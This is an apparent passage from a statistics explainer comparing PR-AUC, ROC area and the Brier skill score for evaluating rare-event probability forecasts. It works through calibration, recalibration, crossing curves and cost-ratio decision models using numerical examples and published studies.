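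The main alternative to PR-AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen event ranks above a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting as half. An uninformative forecast scores 0.5 whatever the base rate.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove a theorem that puts the two areas side by side. Set the threshold at the score of one event. Let F be the false positive rate at that threshold and q the share of all cases above it. Then, averaging over all the events,

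- ROC area = 1 − average of F
- PR-AUC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (F / q)

The second line follows from the definition of precision. False positives make up (1 − π)F of all cases and flagged cases make up q, so (1 − π)F / q is the share of flagged cases that are not events, which is one minus precision. The theorem assumes that no cases tie, but the second line also gives A's AP if q and F include the tied cases.

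The two areas therefore use the same false positive rates but weight them differently. PR-AUC weights each rate by the inverse of the share of cases flagged. For A, that weight is 1 / 0.005 = 200 at the top group's threshold, about 18 at the middle group's and 1 at the bottom group's. At the top group's threshold, a false positive rate of 0.1% lowers precision to 80%.

The weights can be much more uneven when events are rare. If half of all cases are events, a forecaster must flag at least a quarter of the cases to reach a recall of 50%, so the weight at that point is at most 4. With a base rate of 1%, the weight there can be as high as 200.

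When a non-event is ranked immediately above an event, swapping the two corrects a small mistake. According to McDermott and colleagues' second theorem, each such swap raises the ROC area by the same amount, but raises PR-AUC more when it is nearer the top. In a list of ten cases with events in places 2, 5 and 9, AP is (1/2 + 2/5 + 3/9) / 3 = 0.411, and the ROC area is 0.524.

| Correction | Gain in AP | Gain in ROC area |
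|---|---|---|
| Event moves from 2nd to 1st | 0.167 | 0.048 |
| Event moves from 5th to 4th | 0.033 | 0.048 |
| Event moves from 9th to 8th | 0.014 | 0.048 |

The theorem needs a qualification for AP. Moving an event up from place k to place k − 1 raises AP by the precision at place k divided by the product of k − 1 and the number of events, so a swap higher in the list is sure to raise AP more only if precision does not rise further down. Suppose nine non-events come first, followed by four events, a non-event and a fifth event. Swapping places 14 and 15 then raises AP by 0.0048, about twice as much as swapping places 9 and 10. A highly skilful forecast's list rarely begins so badly, but it might in a small sample.

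The two measures differ more for larger corrections. If one event in A's middle group changed places with a non-event in the top group, AP would rise by 0.0146 and the ROC area by 0.0003. If instead one of the ten events in A's bottom group changed places with a non-event in the middle group, AP would rise by 0.0025 and the ROC area by 0.0050. This second swap would move the event above thousands of non-events, all of which count equally in the ROC area. A developer trying to improve A's AP should therefore focus on replacing non-events in the list of 50 with events, while one trying to improve its ROC area should focus on ranking the ten events in the bottom group higher.

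### Is PR-AUC the right measure for imbalanced data?

Machine-learning researchers call data imbalanced when one outcome is much rarer than the other, and many say PR-AUC is the better measure for such data. Their argument starts from the fact that the false positive rate can be tiny even when most warnings are false alarms, as happened with Finley's forecasts. Hughes-Oliver describes a classifier with a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, which looks nearly perfect on a ROC plot. If only one case in a thousand is an event, the classifier's precision is 9%.

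In the standard citation, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) simulated classifiers on 1,000 events and either 1,000 or 10,000 non-events. At a recall of 50%, one classifier had 160 false positives in the balanced data and 1,600 in the imbalanced data, so its precision fell from about 75% to about 25%, but its ROC curve stayed the same. Another classifier had the same ROC area of 0.8 but placed more events near the top of its ranking, and the precision-recall plot showed its advantage there.

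Saito and Rehmsmeier also re-tested five programs that search for a certain kind of gene, using worm data in which 0.8% of the candidates were real. The program with the best ROC area, 0.886, had a PR-AUC of only 0.054. The program with the best PR-AUC, 0.106, had a ROC area of 0.772.

Papers still repeat this argument. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which presents a method for imbalanced data, cites Saito and Rehmsmeier when it calls PR-AUC more informative than the area under the ROC curve. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing measures, also notes that the denominator of the false positive rate contains many non-events.

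McDermott and colleagues reject the general claim that PR-AUC is the better choice when events are rare. A ROC area can sound too good. B's is 0.973, although 60% of the cases in its top group are false alarms. But a researcher choosing between two forecasts only needs to know which scores higher, so the choice of measure should depend on which improvements raise the score. McDermott and colleagues' theorems show that the two areas differ in how much weight they give to improvements at the top of the ranking, and rarity alone is no reason to prefer PR-AUC's weighting. They add that PR-AUC can favor groups with higher base rates.

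They also traced how the claim spread by searching more than 1.5 million papers, partly automating the search with a language model, and found 424 that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only works that do not make the claim. The most cited source was Davis and Goadrich, with 144 citations. That paper recommends precision-recall *curves* for highly imbalanced data because they can reveal differences that ROC curves hide, but it does not say that the *area* under one is a better basis for choosing a model. Readers can focus on the part of a curve that matters to them, but the area combines all parts with fixed weights.

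Davis and Goadrich proved that if one forecast's ROC curve is never below another's, its precision-recall curve is never below the other's either, and that the reverse also holds. Pic, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rely on this result to compare weather forecasts in *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves*. With correct interpolation, the forecast with the larger ROC area can therefore have the smaller precision-recall area only if the curves cross.

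The curves of A and B cross at a recall of about 47%. A has higher precision below that recall, and B has higher precision above it. B has the larger ROC area (0.973 against 0.936), but A has the higher PR-AUC. Davis and Goadrich constructed a more extreme pair of curves, with 20 events and 2,000 non-events. The first had a ROC area of 0.813 and a PR-AUC of 0.514, and the second had 0.875 and 0.038. In the first, over half of the events ranked very high, which was enough to give it the higher PR-AUC despite its smaller ROC area.

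McDermott and colleagues recommend the ROC area when a forecast's use is not yet known, because it values every correction equally. For rare events, however, equal weighting is also a choice. Among 10,000 forecasts with a base rate of 1%, a false positive rate of 10% means 990 false alarms and at most 100 events correctly forecast. Nine-tenths of the ROC plot's width covers even higher false positive rates. A user who can't follow up that many cases has little interest in how two forecasts compare at those rates.

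The case for PR-AUC holds only for users who will act on just the highest-ranked cases and need to avoid false alarms. McDermott and colleagues give the example of a laboratory that can afford to test only the most promising drug molecules. PR-AUC is a poor guide for someone screening for a dangerous disease, even one as rare as a successful drug, because the worst mistakes there are sick patients ranked too low to get any attention.

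## Why can the two measures rank the same forecasts in opposite order?

Forecast A has the higher average precision (AP) and forecast B the higher Brier skill score (BSS). A reversal like this can have two causes. A forecast may rank the cases well but give them the wrong probabilities, which lowers its BSS but does not change its AP. Or both forecasts may be calibrated, as A and B are, but do well in different parts of the ranking. The cause matters because wrong probabilities are often easy to correct, but a weak ranking is not.

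### Good order, wrong probabilities

Suppose A's forecaster sorted the cases into the same three groups but gave them probabilities of 100%, 50% and 1% instead of 80%, 10% and about 0.1%.

| Stated probability | Observed frequency | Squared errors, events | Squared errors, non-events | Total | Total for original A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 40 × 0² = 0 | 10 × 1² = 10 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
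| 50% | 10% | 50 × 0.5² = 12.5 | 450 × 0.5² = 112.5 | 125.0 | 45.0 |
| 1% | about 0.1% | 10 × 0.99² = 9.8 | 9,440 × 0.01² = 0.9 | 10.7 | 10.0 |

The squared errors now total 145.7, compared with 63.0 for the original A and 99.0 for climatology. The BSS is therefore 1 − 145.7 / 99.0 = −0.47, down from 0.364. The order of the groups has not changed, so AP is still 0.403 and the relabelled forecast still beats B on that measure. Almost all the added squared error comes from the middle group, where the forecaster overstated the risk of 500 cases by 40 percentage points.

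Errors of this kind are common in machine learning because many developers deliberately change the base rate of their training data. They discard non-events, duplicate events or create artificial events with a method called SMOTE, so that the rare outcome makes up more of the data. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of that method, explains that a model trained on balanced data learns the wrong base rate and gives the rare outcome too high a probability. If A came from a model trained on equal numbers of events and non-events, its odds would be 99 times too high. Its forecasts for the three groups would be 99.7%, 91.7% and 9.5%, and its BSS would be −3.87, but its AP would still be 0.403.

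*Tipping the Balance* (2026) found that, in a range of published clinical prediction tasks, resampling the training data hardly changed the area under the ROC curve but often made the Brier score worse.

Loveday and colleagues produced a full reversal with simulated forecasts. They drew true probabilities between 0% and 50%, with a base rate of 12.5%, and compared four forecasters. One stated the true probabilities, one halved them, one doubled them, and one added random noise.

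| Forecast | PR-AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.275 | 0.100 |
| Halved | 0.275 | 0.106 |
| Doubled | 0.275 | 0.125 |
| With random noise | 0.224 | 0.108 |

The doubled forecast has the higher PR-AUC because doubling preserves the order, which noise scrambles. But its Brier score is worse than the noisy forecast's, and even worse than the 0.109 that climatology would score.

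Dimitriadis and colleagues compared solar flare forecasts that show a similar reversal, although with the ROC area instead of precision-recall AUC, and for flares that occurred on 30% of days. Trinity College Dublin's forecasts ranked the days better than the Korean Space Weather Agency's, with a ROC area of 0.782 against 0.730, but had a worse Brier score, 0.193 against 0.184, because they overstated the risk.

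### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration replaces each stated probability with an estimate of how often the event happens when that probability is given. For the relabelled A, 100% becomes 80%, 50% becomes 10% and 1% becomes about 0.1%, which brings the BSS back to 0.364. Recalibrating the flare forecasts would lower Trinity's Brier score to 0.159 and the Korean agency's to 0.176, so Trinity would move ahead.

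When forecasts take many values, there are too few cases at each one to use the observed frequency directly. Isotonic regression sorts the cases by stated probability and merges neighboring groups wherever the observed frequency would otherwise fall as the forecast rises. Platt scaling fits a smooth two-parameter curve. One common version stretches and shifts the log-odds, so it can't correct a forecast of exactly 100%, whose log-odds are infinite.

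Recalibration can't add information, so it would not help the flood forecaster who said 5% every day. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) shows that recalibration can improve only the reliability term of a score. Changing the probability assigned to A's middle group can't separate its 50 events from its 450 non-events.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns predictions of rare violence, proves that rescaling scores without changing their order leaves the likelihood ratio (recall divided by the false positive rate) the same at every threshold. For A's top group, this ratio is 0.4 / 0.00101 = 396. Multiplying the base-rate odds of 1 to 99 by 396 gives odds of 4 to 1, or a precision of 80%, whatever probability the forecaster assigns to the group.

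The improvement from recalibration therefore shows how much of a poor Brier score came from miscalibrated probabilities. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses recalibration this way to compare language models. Recalibration lowered the Brier scores of four untrained models by between 0.077 and 0.102, but those of three trained models by at most 0.007. The best trained model still led afterwards, with 0.171 against 0.200 for Claude Opus 5, partly because its ranking was better. Most of the untrained models' deficit came from miscalibration.

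How well recalibration works depends on what distorted the probabilities. If a developer discarded non-events at random, dividing the odds by the right factor (99 in the example above) can undo the shift. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) finds that this correction does not work for SMOTE, because the artificial events also change what the model learns about events. The paper tested two kinds of model on five data sets. In the most unbalanced set, with 70 non-events for every event, discarding non-events raised the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 0.008 to 0.395, largely because so little training data remained. Platt scaling or isotonic regression reduced such gaps by up to 66% and lowered ROC area by about 0.002. But *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* reports simulations in which recalibration could not always correct the distortion from resampling.

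### Why calibrated forecasts can still disagree

Neither forecast A nor forecast B needs recalibration, but B has the higher Brier skill score (BSS) and A has the higher average precision (AP) because of how the two scores are defined.

In a calibrated forecast, the share of events among cases with a stated probability of at least t equals the average of those cases' stated probabilities. That share is the precision at threshold t. Every probability in the average is at least t, so the precision can't be below t.

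AP gives each event the precision at that event's own stated probability, and averages these values over the events. The quantity m, introduced earlier, is the average over the same events of the stated probabilities themselves. Since each precision is at least as high as the corresponding probability,

AP ≥ m

For a calibrated forecast, m = π + (1 − π) BSS. Substituting this, subtracting π from both sides and dividing by 1 − π gives

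(AP − π) / (1 − π) ≥ BSS

The left side is the chance-adjusted PR-AUC, which, like the BSS, is 0 for a constant forecast and 1 for a perfect one. So a calibrated forecast's chance-adjusted PR-AUC is never lower than its BSS. This also holds if the evaluator uses correct interpolation instead of AP, because a random part of a group has the same expected average probability as the whole group.

| | A | B |
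|---|---|---|
| Average probability given to events (m) | 0.370 | 0.384 |
| AP | 0.403 | 0.384 |
| BSS | 0.364 | 0.378 |
| Chance-adjusted PR-AUC | 0.397 | 0.378 |

The two chance-adjusted values are on the same scale as the BSS, and only A's is noticeably higher than its BSS. The difference comes from A's middle group. Each of the 50 events there counts as 10% for the BSS but as 16.4% for AP, because precision is calculated over that group and the 50 cases at 80% ranked above it. That raises A's average by 0.032. B has no group above its 40% group, so its 96 events there count as 40% on both measures. B leads by 0.014 on m, but A gains more from the cases ranked above, enough to put it ahead on AP.

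The gap between the two measures is zero if all the events are in the top group. It is widest when a few very confident forecasts rank above many moderate ones that contain a large share of the events. Suppose one forecaster says 100% for 60 of the 100 events, 40% for 100 cases that include the other 40 events, and 0% for everything else. AP is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.85, while m is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. A second forecaster says 80% for 125 cases that include all 100 events, and 0% for the rest, so AP and m are both 0.80. The first forecaster scores higher on AP, 0.85 to 0.80, and the second scores higher on BSS, 0.80 to 0.76. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, and both margins are larger than those between A and B.

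The two scores can also differ widely when forecasts take many different values. In Loveday and colleagues' simulation, the forecaster who stated the true probabilities had a chance-adjusted PR-AUC of 0.171 and a BSS of 0.086. The higher of two such scores doesn't show that the forecasts have more skill by that measure than by the other.

The inequality can fail when a forecast is miscalibrated, even slightly. Suppose there are 1,000 cases and two events. A forecaster gives 67% to a non-event, 66% and 65% to the two events, and 0% to the rest. The BSS is 0.66, but the chance-adjusted PR-AUC is only 0.58 because the non-event ranks first, by one percentage point. Isotonic regression would merge the three cases into one group at 66.7%, and both measures would then be 0.67.

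### When the measures have to agree

The two measures can't rank two forecasts in opposite order if both forecasts are calibrated and cover the same cases, and one forecast's ROC curve lies on or above the other's throughout. This assumes that PR-AUC is calculated with correct interpolation.

The result for PR-AUC is the theorem by Davis and Goadrich mentioned in the previous section. Both forecasts cover the same cases, so at the same recall they have the same number of true positives. The forecast with the higher ROC curve has no more false positives than the other, so its precision is at least as high. This holds at every recall, so its PR-AUC is also at least as high.

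Explaining the Brier score result requires another diagram. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend three diagrams for judging probability forecasts. A reliability diagram plots observed frequencies against stated probabilities, so the points for a calibrated forecast lie on the diagonal. All three points for the relabelled A would lie below the diagonal. A ROC curve shows discrimination, and it is the same for the original and relabelled A. A Murphy diagram reflects both calibration and discrimination by showing how the forecast performs at every possible threshold.

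A Murphy curve plots a forecast's average penalty against a threshold θ that runs from 0 to 1. Cases with a stated probability above θ are flagged. Each false positive has a penalty of 2θ and each missed event a penalty of 2(1 − θ), so a lower curve is better. At θ = 50%, every mistake has a penalty of 1, so the height of the curve is the share of cases the forecast got wrong. The area under the curve is the Brier score. Relabelling A changes which cases are flagged only where θ lies between an old label and its new one, such as from 10% to 50%, so the curve rises only there.

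For a calibrated forecast, flagging every case with a probability above θ gives the lowest penalty of any point on its ROC curve. Flagging one more case with probability p changes the expected penalty by 2θ(1 − p) − 2(1 − θ)p = 2(θ − p), which lowers it only if p is above θ. If one calibrated forecast's ROC curve lies on or above another's, its penalty is equal or lower at every θ. Its Murphy curve is therefore never higher, and its Brier score can't be worse. Dimitriadis and colleagues show that the same is true of every proper score, since each is a weighted average of these penalties.

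Without calibration, the two measures can rank forecasts in opposite order even when their ROC curves do not cross. The relabelled A's ROC curve lies above the diagonal, which is climatology's curve, so A has the higher PR-AUC. But A's BSS is −0.47, which is worse than climatology's 0.

The choice of interpolation also matters, because the agreement can fail with AP when many cases are tied. Suppose a third forecaster is also calibrated and sorts the same 10,000 cases as follows.

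| Stated probability | Cases | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 50 | 39 |
| 11% | 100 | 11 |
| 10% | 300 | 30 |
| 9% | 100 | 9 |
| about 0.12% | 9,450 | 11 |

The third forecaster never catches more events than A for the same number of flagged cases, so its ROC curve is never above A's. Its BSS is also lower, at 0.348 against 0.364. But its AP is higher, at 0.410 against 0.403, because AP scores every event in a tied group at the precision reached at the end of the group. The third forecaster's groups are smaller, so some of its events are scored at the higher precision reached earlier. With correct interpolation, the area under the precision-recall curve is larger for A, at 0.457 against 0.444, as the theorem implies.

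### Where A and B cross

The curves of A and B cross at a recall of about 47%, so the two measures need not rank them in the same order. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, A's recall is 40% and B's is 7%, if B's user flags part of the 40% group at random. At a false positive rate of 1.5%, A's recall is 55% and B's is 96%.

Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the Murphy curves of two calibrated forecasts cross exactly as many times as their ROC curves. The Murphy curves of A and B cross once, at a threshold of 29.5%. The penalties over all 10,000 cases total 100 for A and 64 for B at a threshold of 20%, and 70 for A and 100 for B at 50%. In the average over all thresholds, B's penalty is reduced by 11.5 relative to A's by the thresholds below the crossing and increased by 10.1 by those above it, so B's total squared error is 1.39 lower.

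B therefore wins on the Brier score by a small margin, because two large differences nearly cancel. A score with other weights could easily give a different result. The logarithmic score gives more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100% and puts B far ahead, with a skill of 0.65 against A's 0.52 relative to climatology. Accuracy at a 50% threshold, which is proper but not strictly proper, puts A ahead by 99.3% to 99.0%.

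Pic and colleagues argue that forecasts can be ranked objectively only when their curves don't cross. Ranking forecasts with crossing curves by a single number requires an assumption about the user, stated or not. This seems right for A and B, since each is better over a wide range of thresholds.

### How to find the cause

The first step is to check each forecast's calibration with a reliability diagram. If a forecast's curve lies far from the diagonal, its BSS may be low because of poor calibration, which PR-AUC doesn't measure. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends splitting a proper score into calibration and discrimination for the same purpose, and shows a case where a model with the larger ROC area scores worse than one that ranks slightly less well but is much better calibrated.

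The next step is to recalibrate both forecasts on cases that will not be used to score them. Dimitriadis and colleagues recalibrate on the evaluation data, while Davis and Goadrich say it is wrong to use the test data to build the best achievable curve. Loveday and colleagues point out that using the same data is acceptable for describing where a score came from, but a claim about how well the recalibrated forecast will predict needs independent data. Reusing the scoring data is riskiest when there are few events. Ranking 100 cases at random, one of them an event, and then applying isotonic regression to those same cases would give an average BSS of 0.04 instead of zero. The separate data must also contain enough events. A thousand cases would include only about five from A's top group, too few to tell an 80% risk from a 60% one.

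The next step is to recalculate both scores. PR-AUC can change along with the BSS because isotonic regression can merge groups and create ties. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado note that a recalibration that never reverses the order of the forecasts leaves the ROC curve unchanged, except for differences in how ties are handled. If the disagreement disappears, wrong probabilities caused it.

If the two measures still rank the forecasts in opposite order, plotting the two ROC curves will show whether they cross. Pooling forecasts from several places can create a crossing, so it helps to plot the curves for each place too. Pic and colleagues constructed two forecasts of extreme values at two locations with the same base rate. One was better at both locations, but the other's values were twice as spread out at the second location. The pooled curves crossed under two published methods of combining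 locations, but not when the evaluators matched the forecasts by the number of cases flagged at each location.

After relabelling, B's BSS is 0.85 higher than A's, while A's AP is 0.018 higher than B's. Recalibration reduces B's lead in BSS to 0.014, and the ROC curves show why that lead remains. The choice between A and B then depends on whether the user will act only on high probabilities or on lower ones as well.

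## Which decisions does each measure represent?

A forecast that helps one user may be of little use to another, because users differ in how high a probability must be before they should act. Suppose a company can protect a substation from a possible flood for $5,000, and an unprotected flood would cost it $100,000. The expected loss without protection is the probability of a flood times $100,000. This exceeds $5,000 when the probability is above 5%, so the company should then protect the substation. The break-even probability is the company's cost ratio, the cost of acting divided by the loss it would prevent.

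*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* traces this model to Ångström's 1922 work on weather warnings. The model assumes that protection always works and costs the same whether or not the event happens.

If floods occur in 100 of 10,000 cases, a company that knows only this base rate should never pay for protection. Forecasts A and B would save it a lot of money over those cases.

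| Policy | Times protected | Unprotected floods | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always protect | 10,000 | 0 | $50.0 million |
| Never protect | 0 | 100 | $10.0 million |
| Follow A | 550 | 10 | $3.75 million |
| Follow B | 240 | 4 | $1.6 million |
| Know every outcome in advance | 100 | 0 | $0.5 million |

The company's regret is how much more it paid than it would have with perfect foresight. Its regret is $3.25 million with A and $1.1 million with B. Each false alarm adds $5,000, and each missed flood adds $95,000, because with perfect foresight the company would still have paid $5,000 for protection. If regret is measured in units of the loss and c is the cost ratio, a false alarm adds c and a missed event adds 1 − c.

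If protection cost $50,000 instead, the cost ratio would be 50% and A would be the better forecast. The company would act only on A's top group and would never act on B. Its regret would be $3.5 million with A and $5 million with B.

### The users behind the Brier score

The Brier score is twice the average regret of a population of users whose cost ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and who each act when the stated probability exceeds their own cost ratio. If the stated probability is p and the event does not happen, every user with a cost ratio c below p has acted needlessly and has a regret of c, which averages p²/2 over the whole population. If the event happens, every user with a cost ratio above p has failed to act and has a regret of 1 − c, which averages (1 − p)²/2. Both averages are half the squared error. The main text of *A Consequentialist Critique* omits the factor of two,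 but the proof in its appendix includes it. A Murphy diagram plots the same doubled regret separately for each cost ratio.

An even spread of cost ratios gives users with ratios below 5% only a twentieth of the weight, though they may be most of the forecast's users when the event is rare and destructive.

Because of this low weight, the Brier score barely reflects a large difference between A and B. For users with cost ratios from 0 to 5%, the regret over 10,000 cases averages 21.1 losses with A, 7.5 with B and 87.5 with climatology. These users would find B far better, but their regret makes up only 3.4% of A's Brier score and 1.2% of B's. The difference in their regret accounts for 1.37 of the 1.39 points of total squared error in B's narrow lead.

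The logarithmic score gives more weight than the Brier score to users with cost ratios near 0% or 100%. It multiplies the regret at each cost ratio c by 1 / [c(1 − c)] before summing, which is about 101 at a cost ratio of 1% and 4 at 50%. The Brier score multiplies by 2 at every cost ratio. Under the logarithmic score, cost ratios from 0.1% to 1% have about as much total weight as those from 1% to 10%. Users with cost ratios below 5% contribute 27% of A's logarithmic score.

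This weighting better matches the likely users of a rare-event forecast, but it may be too extreme. The weight keeps growing as the cost ratio approaches zero, so a few events that follow forecasts near 0% can dominate the result. The same happens as the ratio approaches one, where users act only if they are almost certain the event will occur.

### Users with a fixed number of inspections

A user can decide each case separately from a cost ratio only if there is no limit on how often they can act. A health inspector who can visit only 50 restaurants a month has to compare restaurants with each other and choose the 50 most worthwhile visits, however high or low their probabilities are.

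*A Consequentialist Critique* shows that only the number of true positives matters when the quota is fixed. Suppose the user inspects K cases, P events occur, and TP of them are among the inspected cases. There are then K − TP false alarms and P − TP missed events, so the regret is

c(K − TP) + (1 − c)(P − TP) = cK + (1 − c)P − TP

The first two terms are the same for every forecast, so the best forecast is the one that puts the most events in the top K. Precision and recall at that quota rank forecasts in the same order. Calibration makes no difference as long as at least K cases are worth inspecting.

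A user who makes 50 inspections, choosing at random among tied cases, would expect to find 40 events with A and 20 with B. With 240 inspections, the user would expect to find 59 with A and 96 with B. A is better for up to 116 inspections, and B is better for more than that.

The paper combines this distinction with a question about what is known when someone chooses a forecast. It recommends measures as follows.

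| | Independent decisions | Fixed quota |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost ratio or quota uncertain** | Brier score, logarithmic score | ROC area, PR-AUC |
| **Cost ratio or quota known** | Net benefit, accuracy | Precision or recall at the quota |

Net benefit measures the value of decisions at one cost ratio, and accuracy is the special case in which that ratio is 50%. According to the paper, independent decisions with an uncertain cost ratio are the most common situation in practice. But its survey of 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024, conducted with a language model, found that researchers seldom reported the Brier score. More than half of the papers with yes-or-no classifiers at two of the conferences reported accuracy. At the third, a health conference, PR-AUC was the most common measure, reported in 28% of such papers.

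### Does PR-AUC match any real quota?

The table puts PR-AUC beside the ROC area, but the paper derives a link to decisions only for the ROC area, using a result that David Hand published in 2009. For a calibrated forecast, the ROC area equals 1 − R/[2π(1 − π)], where R is the average regret over users whose cost ratios have the same distribution as the forecaster's probabilities. By this reading, 94.5% of A's users have a cost ratio of about 0.1%, because A states that probability for 94.5% of cases. B's users would have different cost ratios. As Hand objected, a model's estimates of how likely an event is should not determine how much a missed event matters.

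The ROC area can also be interpreted in terms of quotas. If the quota is equally likely to be any number from none of the cases to all of them, the average recall is (1 − π) × ROC area + π/2, so the forecast with the larger ROC area finds more events on average. The ROC area therefore suits users whose quotas are spread this way, but that spread is odd for rare events, because half of these users could inspect more than 5,000 cases to find 100 events.

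For PR-AUC with correct interpolation, the corresponding formula is

PR-AUC = π/2 + (average of precision²) / (2π)

where the average is again over all possible quotas. It comes from integrating precision over recall by parts, using the fact that precision equals π times recall divided by the share of cases inspected. For A, the average of precision² is 0.00904, which gives 0.005 + 0.00904 / 0.02 = 0.457, as calculated earlier.

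Small quotas contribute most of this average because precision is usually highest at the top of the ranking. Quotas of 550 or fewer make up about 5% of all possible quotas but contribute 84% of A's average. The average is therefore much closer than the ROC area to what someone with limited resources needs.

The squaring is harder to justify, because a user with 50 inspections would normally value each additional event equally. At a quota of 50, A finds twice as many events as B, but its squared precision is four times as high. Raising the number of events found from 20 to 40 adds three times as much to PR-AUC as raising it from 0 to 20. No distribution of quotas can justify this difference, because the regret at any fixed quota falls by the same amount for each event found.

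A user who knows roughly how many inspections they can make does not need PR-AUC, because they can average recall over the plausible quotas. If the quota is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 300, the user finds an average of 55 events with A and 76 with B, so B is the better choice although A has the higher PR-AUC. PR-AUC suits users with small quotas better than the ROC area does, but average recall directly measures the share of events they can expect to find.

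### When the better test has the worse Brier score

The Brier score has a similar problem with implausible users. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, describe a surgeon deciding whether to remove lymph nodes that a cancer may have spread to. Removing them is fairly harmless, while missing the spread leads to a recurrence, so the surgeon should remove them even when the probability of spread is low. The cancer has spread in 20% of patients, and two tests are available.

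| | Sensitive test | Specific test |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 5% |
| Brier score, results read as 0% or 100% | 0.410 | 0.140 |
| Brier score, results read as observed frequencies | 0.139 | 0.117 |
| Net benefit at a cost ratio of 5% | 0.169 | 0.098 |

Lower Brier scores are better, so the more specific test scores better by either method of calculation, even though it misses half of the patients whose cancer has spread. Net benefit, for which higher is better, is TP/N − (FP/N) × c / (1 − c), where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among N patients and c is the cost ratio. At a cost ratio of 5%, 19 unnecessary operations count as much as one missed cancer, and the more sensitive test has the higher net benefit.

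The specific test even has a lower net benefit than operating on everybody, which has a net benefit of 0.158. Operating on nobody has a net benefit of zero, yet its Brier score is 0.2, better than the 0.8 for operating on everybody. Assel and colleagues find the same problem with miscalibrated models. A model that overestimated the risk had a worse Brier score than one that underestimated it (0.171 against 0.154), but a higher net benefit at a 5% threshold.

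For doctors who follow the test results, the two tests have the same net benefit at a cost ratio of 20%. The sensitive test is better below that ratio and the specific test is better above it, so four-fifths of the Brier score's weight falls on people who should choose the specific test, a group that does not include the surgeon. The example shows that an average over all users can be wrong for a particular group. This is a good reason not to choose a clinical test by its Brier score alone, but it does not show that averaging regret is a mistake.

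*A Consequentialist Critique* replies by averaging only over plausible cost ratios, from a to b. To calculate this bounded Brier score:

1. Replace any stated probability below a with a, and any above b with b.
2. Calculate the Brier score of these new probabilities.
3. Subtract the score that perfect forecasts would get after the same replacement.
4. Divide by b − a.

With a range of 5% to 20%, the sensitive test scores 0.12 and the specific test 0.18, so the sensitive test now has the better (lower) score. For A and B, a range of 0% to 5% changes every forecast above 5% to 5%. The skill score relative to climatology on the same range is then 0.76 for A and 0.91 for B. With a range of 40% to 60%, the skill score is 0.30 for A and zero for B.

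The paper also applies the method to a rare event, using data on breast cancer risk. Published guidance differs on whether doctors should offer the preventive drug tamoxifen at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. The paper compares two versions of a machine-learning model, one trained in the usual way and one trained to focus on a 2% threshold. The second had a worse ordinary Brier score (0.0415 against 0.0263) but a better bounded score between 1.66% and 3% (0.000545 against 0.000662). Doctors choosing by the ordinary score would have rejected the model that was more useful for this decision.

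Choosing a range discards information. If the range ends at 5%, forecasts of 6% and 60% get the same score. The bounded score is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster whose belief lies outside the range can misstate that belief without penalty.

The choice of range can also determine whether A or B scores better. B beats A on any range wholly below 29.5%, and A is at least as good as B on any range wholly above it. Evaluators should therefore set the range from the users' costs before they see the scores. If they know the exact cost ratio, they can report the net benefit or regret at that ratio instead of averaging over a range.

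### The STRATOS recommendations for medicine

A group within STRATOS, an international initiative that gives guidance on statistical methods, assessed 32 measures for medical prediction models in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). The group recommends that studies always report the ROC area, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the event. Neither PR-AUC nor the Brier skill score is on the list.

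In the preprint *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) call PR-AUC "inadvisable" for models that support medical decisions. They object that it mixes discrimination with usefulness without making explicit how harmful each kind of error is, has no clear interpretation, depends on the base rate and does not directly use true negatives, the patients correctly spared an intervention.

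The objection about costs is stronger than the one about true negatives. In a fixed set of cases, the number of true negatives follows from the numbers of events, true positives and false positives. The regret formula also shows that true negatives add nothing to the comparison for a user with a fixed quota. But PR-AUC assigns weights to different errors, and a doctor who can treat every patient above a given risk has no reason to accept those weights. Van Calster and colleagues limit their advice to medical decisions and make no claim about tasks such as finding lesions in an image, where true negatives may not be well defined.

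The group is less critical of the Brier skill score, which it also calls the scaled Brier score, and considers it acceptable but not essential. The score is strictly proper and convenient for comparing models on the same data. However, developers usually learn more about what to improve by assessing discrimination and calibration separately, and neither these assessments nor the skill score can show whether using the model leads to better decisions.

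In the group's own example, ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant, underestimated the risk in a study of 894 women, 49% of whom had malignant tumors. Recalibration raised its Brier skill score from 0.469 to 0.526 and left its PR-AUC at 0.895. But the net benefit at 10%, a threshold often recommended for advanced surgery, rose only from 0.443 to 0.444. Doctors who use that threshold would gain almost nothing from the recalibration, even though the improvement in the skill score looks substantial.

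### Why not score only the events?

Scoring only the cases in which the event happened rewards forecasters for overstating the risk, which is a problem even for someone who cares mainly about missed events. A forecaster who always said 100% would get a perfect score of 0. The average squared error over the events alone is 0.52 for A and 0.39 for B. It is only 0.22 for the relabelled A from the previous section, which overstates the risk and has a Brier skill score of −0.47 over all cases.

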